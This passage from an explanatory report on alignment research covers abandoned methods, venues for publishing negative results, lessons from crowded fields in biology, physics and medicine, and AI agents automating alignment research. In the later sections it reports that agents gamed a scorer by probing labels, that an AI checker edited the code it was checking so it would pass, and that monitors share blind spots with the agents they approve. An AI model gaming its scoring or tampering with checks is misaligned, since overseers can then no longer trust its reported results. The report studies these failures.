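| Inverse scaling (tasks on which larger models do worse) | Contest ended, related effects still under study | A final report with a revised conclusion | Revised verdict |
| Externalised reasoning oversight | Continues under another name | New research | Absorption |
| MIRI's 2017 programme | Mostly dropped | The decision and reasons | Announcement without evidence |
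| Conjecture's cognitive software | Unknown | No public safety output in 2025 | Can't yet be classified |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Contrast-consistent search could count as absorbed, since people still work on extracting knowledge without labels. It has a different code because its central claim, that consistency singles out what a model knows, turned out to be false, and its successors need other ideas. MIRI's programme could count as a negative result if an expert team losing hope is enough evidence. It is listed separately in the table because nobody outside MIRI can check the conclusion.

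None of the six clearly faded in silence, but we can't infer from this how common silent fading is. All six came from published accounts, so a method that disappeared without one was very unlikely to make the list.

Even with a proper sample, coders couldn't treat a missing heading as proof that the work had stopped, because the 2025 review groups work more by type of solution and less around well-known people than earlier editions did. According to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, the reviewers contacted people from most of the programmes that seemed inactive or without output to ask whether the review had missed anything. Coders should do the same, and they should also open every paper. A commenter from the company AE Studio found that the review had listed three of the company's outputs under titles that don't exist, although the links were right.

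### Places to publish a failure

In *The Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that a new peer-reviewed alignment journal was open for submissions. A September policy statement, *Organization, Personnel, and Scope* (2026), includes the sentence "Negative results are in scope and we would like more of them." It mentions impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published results, and failed attempts to formalise an idea when the authors can explain the failure.

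The journal will probably help theorists more than experimenters. Its editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. They expect to reject, without review, interpretability papers that report findings from a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They also plan to turn away unprincipled training techniques judged mainly by performance, and work on attacks and defences that doesn't engage with theory. The proof that any yes-or-no property can satisfy contrast-consistent search would fit well. The DeepMind team's SAE experiments might qualify as a test of a general claim, but a student's report that a method didn't work on one model almost certainly wouldn't. MIRI's 2017 programme wouldn't have qualified either, at least as Soares described it in 2020, because he couldn't say why it had failed.

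It is too early to judge the results. The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early, and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. In late October its website listed four papers under review, with three of the nine reviewer places filled. None of the four is about a failed experiment. The closest is an "anti-literature review", which collects the limitations of 23 approaches to controlling superintelligent AI, including debate, interpretability and steering.

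Workshops are a better match for failed experiments. Machine learning already has some for negative results, including I Can't Believe It's Not Better and the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP. Their papers are usually short, but the Alignment Journal will consider greatly expanded versions of workshop papers.

For most quick trials, though, even a workshop paper is more than the result warrants. Researchers can record the set-up, the result and the reason for stopping in a forum post of a page or two. The DeepMind snippets are longer, but they show that experienced researchers will publish unpolished work and that readers will value it.

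### Reasons not to write up every failure

Writing takes time that people could spend on research. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects very capable AI within two years might think "We can't be standing around writing". MIRI made the related point that trying to rescue its programme would take time away from finding better plans.

Whether a write-up is worth the time depends mostly on its length. Suppose a quick trial takes ten working days and a short note takes two. If a hundred people each spend ten minutes reading the note, that adds about two more days. The note then saves time overall if it has more than a 40% chance of stopping one other team from repeating the trial. A full paper that takes 30 days to write would have to prevent at least three repeats, even before counting reading time. During a wave, many people are considering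 the same obvious experiments, so a short note will often save time overall, though it may not for an odd idea that nobody else is likely to have.

A more serious objection is that weak negative results mislead people. If a method has a 50% chance of working and a careless trial would detect a working method only 10% of the time, a failed trial should lower the probability only to 47%. A reader who mistakes it for a careful trial, with an 80% chance of detection, will lower the probability to 17% and may drop a good idea. Researchers underrated SAEs for steering for over a year partly because *AxBench* relied on poor labels, even though *AxBench* was much more thorough than most quick trials.

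Readers can also mistake one result for the whole case. In the discussion under Smith and colleagues' post, Neel Nanda found it awkward to present the probing experiment alongside his overall change of mind about SAEs, because the experiment was only one factor, though more emotionally salient than the others.

These are good reasons to describe failures carefully, but not to hide them. If people publish only their successes, careless trials still mislead readers, because lucky results appear without the failures that would put them in perspective. Teams can prevent much of the harm by publishing a short note on the model, data, time spent and baseline, and on whether the same set-up ever detected an effect they knew was there. If they never checked, readers need to know that too.

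## Do crowded, fast-moving topics in other sciences reach reliable answers?

Crowded topics in other sciences produce many unreliable individual findings, but some still reach a sound answer within weeks. Alignment has had too few research waves for a controlled comparison, so the best evidence comes from biology, medicine and physics.

### Popular proteins

Biologists have studied some yeast proteins far more than others, which lets researchers compare popular topics with unpopular ones. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann (2009), in *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research*, used software to collect 62,864 published statements that two yeast proteins or genes interact. They checked these statements against experiments that test nearly all possible pairs at once. Such experiments produce many errors, but the errors don't depend on how popular a protein is.

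Popularity could make a topic's findings less reliable in two ways. Competition might make each study worse, for example by tempting researchers to adjust their analysis until the result is positive. And the more teams test the same false idea, the more likely it is that one of them will get a positive result by luck.

The second problem can arise even if every team does good work. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true, and a test gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. If one team tests each hypothesis, 64% of those with a positive result are true. If ten teams test each one, the share of true hypotheses among those with at least one positive result is only

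$$\frac{0.1\,(1-0.2^{10})}{0.1\,(1-0.2^{10}) + 0.9\,(1-0.95^{10})} \approx 22\%$$

Pfeiffer and Hoffmann found both effects, and the second was about ten times as large. Their estimates imply that if both partners in an interaction appear ten times as often in the literature, the odds that the mass experiments confirm any one statement fall by about 9%. With the same increase, the odds that they confirm an interaction reported at least once fall by about 60%.

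However, the mass experiments confirmed up to 40% of interactions that appeared more than 50 times in the literature, compared with 8% of those that appeared fewer than three times. So in a crowded field, a finding reported many times deserves more trust than one reported once.

Some of the unconfirmed interactions may be real but occur only under special conditions, and researchers may have found more of these for popular proteins. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann accept that this could explain part of the decline.

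Alignment waves are prone to the same kind of lucky result, because when many researchers try a method on dozens of tasks, they will probably find one that favours it. But alignment has no equivalent of the mass experiments. An equivalent would have to run every published method on the same tasks, regardless of how popular each method is.

### Early extremes

Early results also tend to swing from one extreme to the other when experiments are quick. In *Early extreme contradictory estimates in published research*, Ioannidis and Trikalinos compared 44 questions about genes and disease (534 studies) with 37 questions about medical treatments (384 randomised trials). Genetic studies usually take much less time than trials. For each question, the researchers added the results year by year and noted when the most and least favourable ones appeared.

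In 22 of the genetic questions, the most favourable result appeared at the first comparison, while the least favourable appeared first in only 10. The pattern reversed at the second comparison, where the most favourable result appeared in 5 questions and the least favourable in 15. If the order were random, neither extreme would tend to come first. The clinical trials showed no such pattern.

The journal version, *Early extreme contradictory estimates may appear in published research* (2005), adds that the results of the genetic studies differed less as evidence accumulated. The researchers hypothesized that controversial results attract investigators and editors, so journals publish striking contradictions quickly.

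Slower research has a milder version of the problem. According to MinnPost's *Mayo Clinic* (2018), researchers at the clinic found that more than a third of early trials of treatments for chronic conditions substantially exaggerated the benefit, judging by later trials.

Alignment experiments are quick and often exploratory, so they have more in common with the genetic studies. If the pattern carries over, the first strong rebuttal deserves as much caution as the first claim. Researchers judged steering with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) harshly in early 2025, then less harshly after choosing features with better labels, which fits the pattern. But the genetic studies of each question all estimated the same quantity, so later results could settle around a stable value. Alignment follow-ups often change the model, the task and the measure together, so there is less reason to expect them to converge.

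### What racing does to quality

Fear of being beaten can lower the quality of individual studies. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the same protein archive in which they had counted scooped projects. The archive includes objective quality scores for each structure, such as how fine a detail the data can show. For 20,434 newly solved structures, they used facts available in advance to predict how many citations each would attract, then compared promising projects, at the 90th percentile, with unpromising ones, at the 10th.

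The promising projects were over 60% more likely to end in a race. Researchers finished them about two and a half months faster, and the projects' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Structures of important proteins might be of lower quality because those proteins are harder to work on. To check, Hill and Stein used structures from publicly funded groups whose job is to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, so they have less reason to hurry. The quality of their structures also fell as projects became more promising, but less steeply than that of other groups. Subtracting their decline from the other groups' decline leaves a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein regard as a conservative estimate of the effect of competition.

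They also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists, asking some to imagine that a rival was likely and others that a rival was unlikely. The first group expected to spend 11 months finishing a project, while the second expected to spend 17. The first group also planned slightly fewer quality checks. Researchers in nine other fields, none of them computer science, mostly responded in the same direction.

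Later teams made up about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to start again with new crystals. Assuming $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate the cost at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. They contrast this with a 1960 survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If its author had rushed out half of it, someone else could have added the missing species without repeating his work.

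A flawed alignment paper is usually cheaper to correct than a flawed protein structure. Second Look Research estimated that rerunning an important experiment would cost up to about $5,000, and a team that releases its code lets others build on its work. But structural biologists can see from the archive's scores that a structure is poor, whereas a badly tuned baseline in an alignment paper may go unnoticed until somebody reruns the experiment.

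### Why more replication may not be enough

In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated a scientific community in which even frequent replication doesn't drive out careless work. The community has 100 laboratories, none of which cheat. More effort reduces a laboratory's false positives but slows it down. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis but no negative ones. At each step, one laboratory closes and a new one copies the methods of a successful one, sometimes with small random changes.

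Their formulas show why carelessness pays. Both laboratories below detect 80% of true effects and test only new hypotheses.

| | Careful laboratory | Careless laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Studies per 100 time steps | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| Chance that a false hypothesis tests positive | 5% | 20% |
| Papers published per 100 time steps | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Share of those papers that are wrong | 36% | 69% |

The careless laboratory publishes two and a half times as much, so its methods spread.

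Smaldino and McElreath then added replication under very favourable conditions. Journals published every replication, and a laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it gained from a new publication. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. In a simpler version of the model, frequent replication could make careful laboratories more successful on average, but a few careless ones always escaped detection and had the best records of all. In the full model, new laboratories copy those with the best records.

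The simulation shows only that this can happen, but Smaldino and McElreath also offer some real-world evidence. In 44 reviews of social and behavioural research from 1960 to 2011, studies had on average only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve despite decades of warnings.

The simulated replicators chose papers at random from a literature of up to a million. In an alignment wave, critics target the famous claims first, so a careless result that attracts attention is much less likely to escape detection. The simulation also ran for a million steps, whereas a wave ends within about two years. The copying of methods is the part of the simulation most likely to apply to alignment. If a quick and careless method produces papers, newcomers may adopt it before anyone has checked it.

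In a related model, McElreath and Smaldino found that suppressing failed replications made the published record less reliable, but suppressing failed tests of new ideas often did no harm or even helped. This suggests that failed replications should come first when journals have limited space. It doesn't justify hiding failed trials, because the model leaves out the time people waste repeating failures they never heard about.

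### LK-99

In July 2023, Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues in South Korea claimed that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance, and one that worked in everyday conditions would be very valuable. Making LK-99 required only a furnace and common ingredients, including lead, copper and phosphorus.

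Laboratories in several countries made LK-99 and began posting results within about ten days of the claim that it was a superconductor. Some saw fragments partly float above a magnet, which seemed to support the claim. By mid-August, most specialists had concluded that LK-99 was not a superconductor.

Copper sulphide, an impurity that the recipe produces, was the main cause of the apparent superconductivity. The Korean team had reported a sharp drop in resistance at about 104 °C, and the chemist Prashant Jain recognised this as the temperature at which copper sulphide changes its structure. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences found a similar drop in a sample with a lot of copper sulphide but not in one with little. A Max Planck group in Germany grew crystals without sulphur, and these were insulators. Ordinary magnetism could explain the partial floating.

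Repeating the recipe exactly would not have been enough, because every laboratory that followed it would have made the same impurity. Researchers exposed this shared flaw, the kind described in the earlier probability model, by changing how they made the material.

Physicists also agreed in advance that a superconductor must lose all electrical resistance and expel magnetic fields. But agreement alone doesn't guarantee a quick answer. In October 2020, another team claimed room-temperature superconductivity in a material under more than two million times atmospheric pressure. Few laboratories could attempt that experiment, and the journal *Nature* took almost two years to retract the paper.

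### Hydroxychloroquine and RECOVERY

Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, became a popular candidate for treating COVID-19 in March 2020 after a non-randomised French study of 36 patients. Researchers around the world rushed to test it. *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019* counted 562 randomised COVID-19 trials by 8 June, of which 132 included hydroxychloroquine or its close relative chloroquine, more than any other treatment.

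Most COVID-19 trials were too small. According to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, the typical randomised trial planned for 134 patients in each group. If 20% of untreated patients die, a trial needs 906 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that cuts deaths by a quarter. With 134, the chance is about 19%.

If seven teams each run a trial of that size and the drug works, on average only one or two will get a statistically significant result. Someone who counts successes and failures will probably conclude that the drug is useless. If the teams combined their patients in one trial, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Sacks and North (2021) did a similar calculation for trials in the United States and found that merging all the trials of one class of treatment would have raised the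 chance of detecting a given reduction in deaths to more than 98%.

RECOVERY, a British trial, took the combined approach. Hospitals across the country followed one simple plan, assigned patients at random to one of several treatments or to usual care, and counted deaths within 28 days. The trial enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, and on 5 June its leaders announced that hydroxychloroquine did not benefit hospital patients. In the full results for 4,716 patients, 27.0% of those who received the drug died, compared with 25.0% of those who didn't. In 14 months, RECOVERY enrolled almost 40,000 people at more than 180 sites, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *PJ view*, and tested more treatments than any other trial.

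Few other COVID-19 trials were as useful. In 2020, Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration estimated that about 6% of trial arms (groups of patients who receive the same treatment) would produce data that doctors could act on, according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force Soul Searching Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*. She and Kevin Bugin reported in 2021 that about 5% of arms were both randomised and large enough, a figure that PharmTech (2021) also gave. Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022) used different criteria in *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* and judged 29.9% of early trials informative. The wave of trials also displaced other medical research.

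Fretheim (2021), in *COVID-19*, defends small trials, arguing that they add to a body of evidence that reviewers can later combine, and that for many public health measures the alternative is no trial at all. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2021), in *Much ado about something*, dispute the idea that some trial evidence must be better than none. Fretheim was writing about measures such as face masks, for which a large enough trial may be unattainable, whereas one was clearly attainable for hydroxychloroquine.

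A shared plan wasn't enough by itself to make a trial succeed. BioCentury's *Mastering master protocols* examined 16 COVID-19 trials that tested treatments under a common set of rules, and found that only RECOVERY and REMAP-CAP had delivered what that design promised.

### Which alignment questions resemble these cases?

Researchers could check the LK-99 claim without a central organiser because the claimed effect was so large that testing one pure crystal gave strong evidence. Any benefit from hydroxychloroquine would have been small compared with the differences between patients, so researchers needed thousands of patients and a single shared plan. In both cases, though, many people could run the test, and they agreed on what to measure.

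The claim that Othello-GPT had no linear representation of the board was like the claim that LK-99 was a superconductor, in that one accurate probe was enough to refute it. Alignment researchers have an advantage over the physicists who tested LK-99 because they can work on an exact copy of the network. The physicists had to make their own samples and could not be sure they had made the right material.

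Testing debate with human judges is more like testing hydroxychloroquine. If debate raises judges' accuracy from 75% to 80%, an experiment needs about 1,100 independent judgements with debate and 1,100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and more if each judge answers several questions. Several universities using the same questions and rules could reach that number sooner than any of them alone, and their combined result would be much easier to interpret than a series of small studies with different designs.

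A team studying how models behave can easily run the same prompt thousands of times, but like measuring one patient thousands of times, this gives a precise answer about only one model and one prompt. A claim about language models in general needs evidence from many different models and situations. Palisade Research's large shutdown study, for example, used only one basic task. A coordinated study would do more good by adding tasks than by adding runs.

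Some of the most important alignment questions differ from both cases. Researchers don't agree on how to measure whether an SAE has found a model's real concepts, so a larger study would only measure the disputed quantity more precisely. Researchers also can't directly test whether much more capable systems will resist shutdown, because those systems don't exist yet. By contrast, the laboratories that tested LK-99 could make the material themselves, and RECOVERY's hospitals were already full of patients.

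## Does the answer change when AI systems can run the experiments?

The answer changes for questions with a reliable score. In two 2026 studies, teams of AI agents went through something like a whole research wave in a few days, proposing methods, testing them, reading one another's results and trying again. This automation greatly reduces both the time it takes to reach a conclusion and the hours researchers spend on it. It doesn't by itself make the conclusion more likely to be right, and it leaves people with far more results to check.

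### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

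The agents' methods were less impressive outside the setting where they were developed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding. The second-best made coding results worse. One of the top methods brought no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system.

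The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

### Ten alignment failures

The larger study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, came in August and covered ten well-known problems, including deception, obeying jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to improve a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

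Other agents first surveyed the literature. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing its results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model and posted the result for all five agents to read. The rounds continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

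Each problem had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the new method had closed:

$$c = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is $(0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.1)^{1/3} = 40\%$. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall.

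Several safeguards made the score harder to game. The agents had the benchmarks' names but not the test questions, and another benchmark was hidden from them entirely. A monitoring model checked the code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours per idea. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it the same way.

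| Problem | Human ideas | Hours until the agents beat the best one | Gap closed by the agents' best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 14.5 | 67% |
| Deception | 6 | 9.7 | 82% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 7.4 | 26% |
| Social bias | 4 | 6.7 | 60% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 3.5 | 41% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 3 | 2.8 | 79% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0.0 | 96% |

The average was 6.4 hours. At about $4 per agent-hour, five agents working that long cost roughly $130, excluding training compute. Eight hours of a participant's time cost $1,200.

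The comparison favored the agents, as the researchers acknowledge. The people had to submit an idea without seeing it tested, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 attempts per problem. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A single round of feedback might have fixed that.

The agents' score is also the best of many noisy measurements. If 150 methods were equally good, the top scorer would land about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value by luck. The study is good evidence that cheap trial and error beats expert guesses made without trials. It is much weaker evidence on whether the agents would beat experts who could also run experiments.

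Starting from human ideas didn't help either. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own. But the agents in all sixty runs had access to the same survey of human research, so this doesn't show that they could do without human ideas.

### How far the improvements carried over

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also appeared for almost every problem under Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents new scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. Petri is the test least affected by selection, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to audit.

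The results depended heavily on having several benchmarks. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on one unseen benchmark, and it widened the gap by 12% on another. The methods from three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also generalized poorly.

Even with several benchmarks, the last part of the search may have achieved little. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7 on Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer. A middling method lowered the score to 2.5, and the winning method lowered it to 2.1. For deception, the winning method did no better than a middling one. The researchers tested only four methods on each of the two problems, so they don't treat this as a firm result.

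For all ten problems, the methods also lowered scores on a test of following detailed instructions, and for five problems the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed the check on general abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says more cautiously that the methods "largely" preserved the model's abilities.

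The researchers list other limits. Benchmarks and audits are only stand-ins for behaviour in real use, and no benchmark exists for failures nobody has identified yet. Nobody tested whether the improvements survive further training. Some serious failures may appear only when a model works for days, and agents can't try hundreds of ideas if each trial takes that long.

In an early test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its work closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was trying to improve the Petri score in this test, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

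Both studies therefore show that fast search works where researchers have already defined success and can measure it in several ways. They give little help with questions that lack an agreed test, such as whether a sparse autoencoder has found a model's real concepts.

### Who checks the results?

The August agents produced 1,601 methods in a matter of days. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that people took an average of 2.2 hours to check a piece of interpretability research by running its code. At that rate, one person would need about 3,500 hours, or nearly two working years, to check all 1,601 methods.

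Bai and colleagues built an AI checker and tested it on 30 pieces of research, ten written by people and twenty by AI agents. It reran the code, compared the results with the claims and tested whether the findings held on new models or data, usually in an hour or less. It agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time and found 67 of the 87 problems the experts had found, plus 51 they had missed. When it couldn't run the code, agreement fell to about 45%.

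The checker found the extra 51 problems partly because it had three attempts at each piece and reported a problem if any attempt found one, whereas a single person checked each piece once. The experts also co-wrote the study. In early runs, the checker sometimes edited the code it was supposed to be checking so that the code would pass.

Repeating a published study is a poor test of an AI researcher if the model has memorized the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent redo six analyses of how parts of a language model perform a task. Its explanations often matched the published ones. But when the team prompted the agent's underlying model about one of the analyses without giving it any data, it named the specific components and their roles from memory.

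Some disagreements exposed weaknesses in the original work. One paper had described a component as attending to the previous word, but in a wider test that word received the most attention only 42% of the time. An automated replication can therefore be useful even when it doesn't match the paper, as long as someone investigates why.

### Would many agents make the same mistakes?

The agents in the August study and the monitor that approved their code came from the same model. The models that ran and judged the Petri audits were also versions of Claude. If these models shared a blind spot, the resulting errors could have passed every automated check.

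Using different companies' models would help, but perhaps not much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

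independent ones. With $\rho = 0.77$, three models are worth 1.2 independent forecasters, and even a thousand would be worth only 1.3. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. At 0.2, three people are worth 2.1.

The gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest, because the human range comes from other research and a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But the problem extends beyond forecasting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance.

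AI-generated research ideas are also somewhat alike. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five models and five agent designs. The ideas were 7.5% less varied than human papers in the same areas, and mixing the models' ideas didn't bring the variety up to the human level.

In the August study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the basic technique that dominated the literature. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues started five agents from five different human ideas, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Later in the run, typically about ten of every eleven methods belonged to one family. In the April study, by contrast, giving each agent a different direction kept the search varied and led to much better scores, and nobody has explained why the two studies differ.

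Analysing data may be less of a problem. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents a dataset on immigration and support for social policy that 73 human teams had already analysed. Each agent was run 20 times. One agent's choices of method varied as much as the human teams' did, and the other's varied more. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams' estimates.

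The agents' conclusions were easier to sway than their estimates. When the prompt asked for results that supported the hypothesis, one agent declared it supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. A hundred agents given the same leading instructions could therefore agree on a conclusion that their estimates don't support.

Shared mistakes do limited harm when a good benchmark exists, because a bad method gets a bad score whatever the agents think of it. They matter more when agents have to judge what the evidence means. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten AI-written papers that each suggest the next model is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers, as with trials that share a flaw.

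The four researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, also expect mistakes in AI research to be unusually hard to spot. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people miss. Most sciences eventually correct such mistakes, but a company that wrongly concludes a powerful model is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

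### Retesting abandoned methods

Cheap trials do make it more practical to retry a random sample of dropped methods, such as the 50 in the earlier example. At 80 hours per method and $150 an hour, human researchers would cost $600,000. At the April study's $22 per agent-hour, which includes computing, agents would cost $88,000 and could finish within a week if they worked in parallel. If each result took 2.2 hours to check, one person could check all 50 in about three weeks.

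The agents would need instructions to try particular methods, since those left to choose mostly follow the popular literature. They would also need the original code. Alizadeh and colleagues found that when their agents had a published study's code, they reproduced its numbers exactly. With only a description of the methods, the agents almost never matched the numbers exactly, though they got the direction and statistical significance right 69% to 78% of the time. A retest without the code might therefore fail only because the agent had built something different.

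Failures on small models can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed on the small models in their study but might work on more capable ones.

In the April study, a method that scored 0.93 used contrast-consistent search to help decide which of the weak teacher's labels to trust. The claim that contrast-consistent search finds what a model knows had failed by 2023. The result shows that a discredited method can still be useful as a component of another, but it doesn't support the original claim, because the combined method relied on the teacher's labels to tell "true" from "false".

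Automated research could also leave a better record of failed attempts, because the April agents' logs include them by default. Wen and colleagues suggest making such logs searchable.
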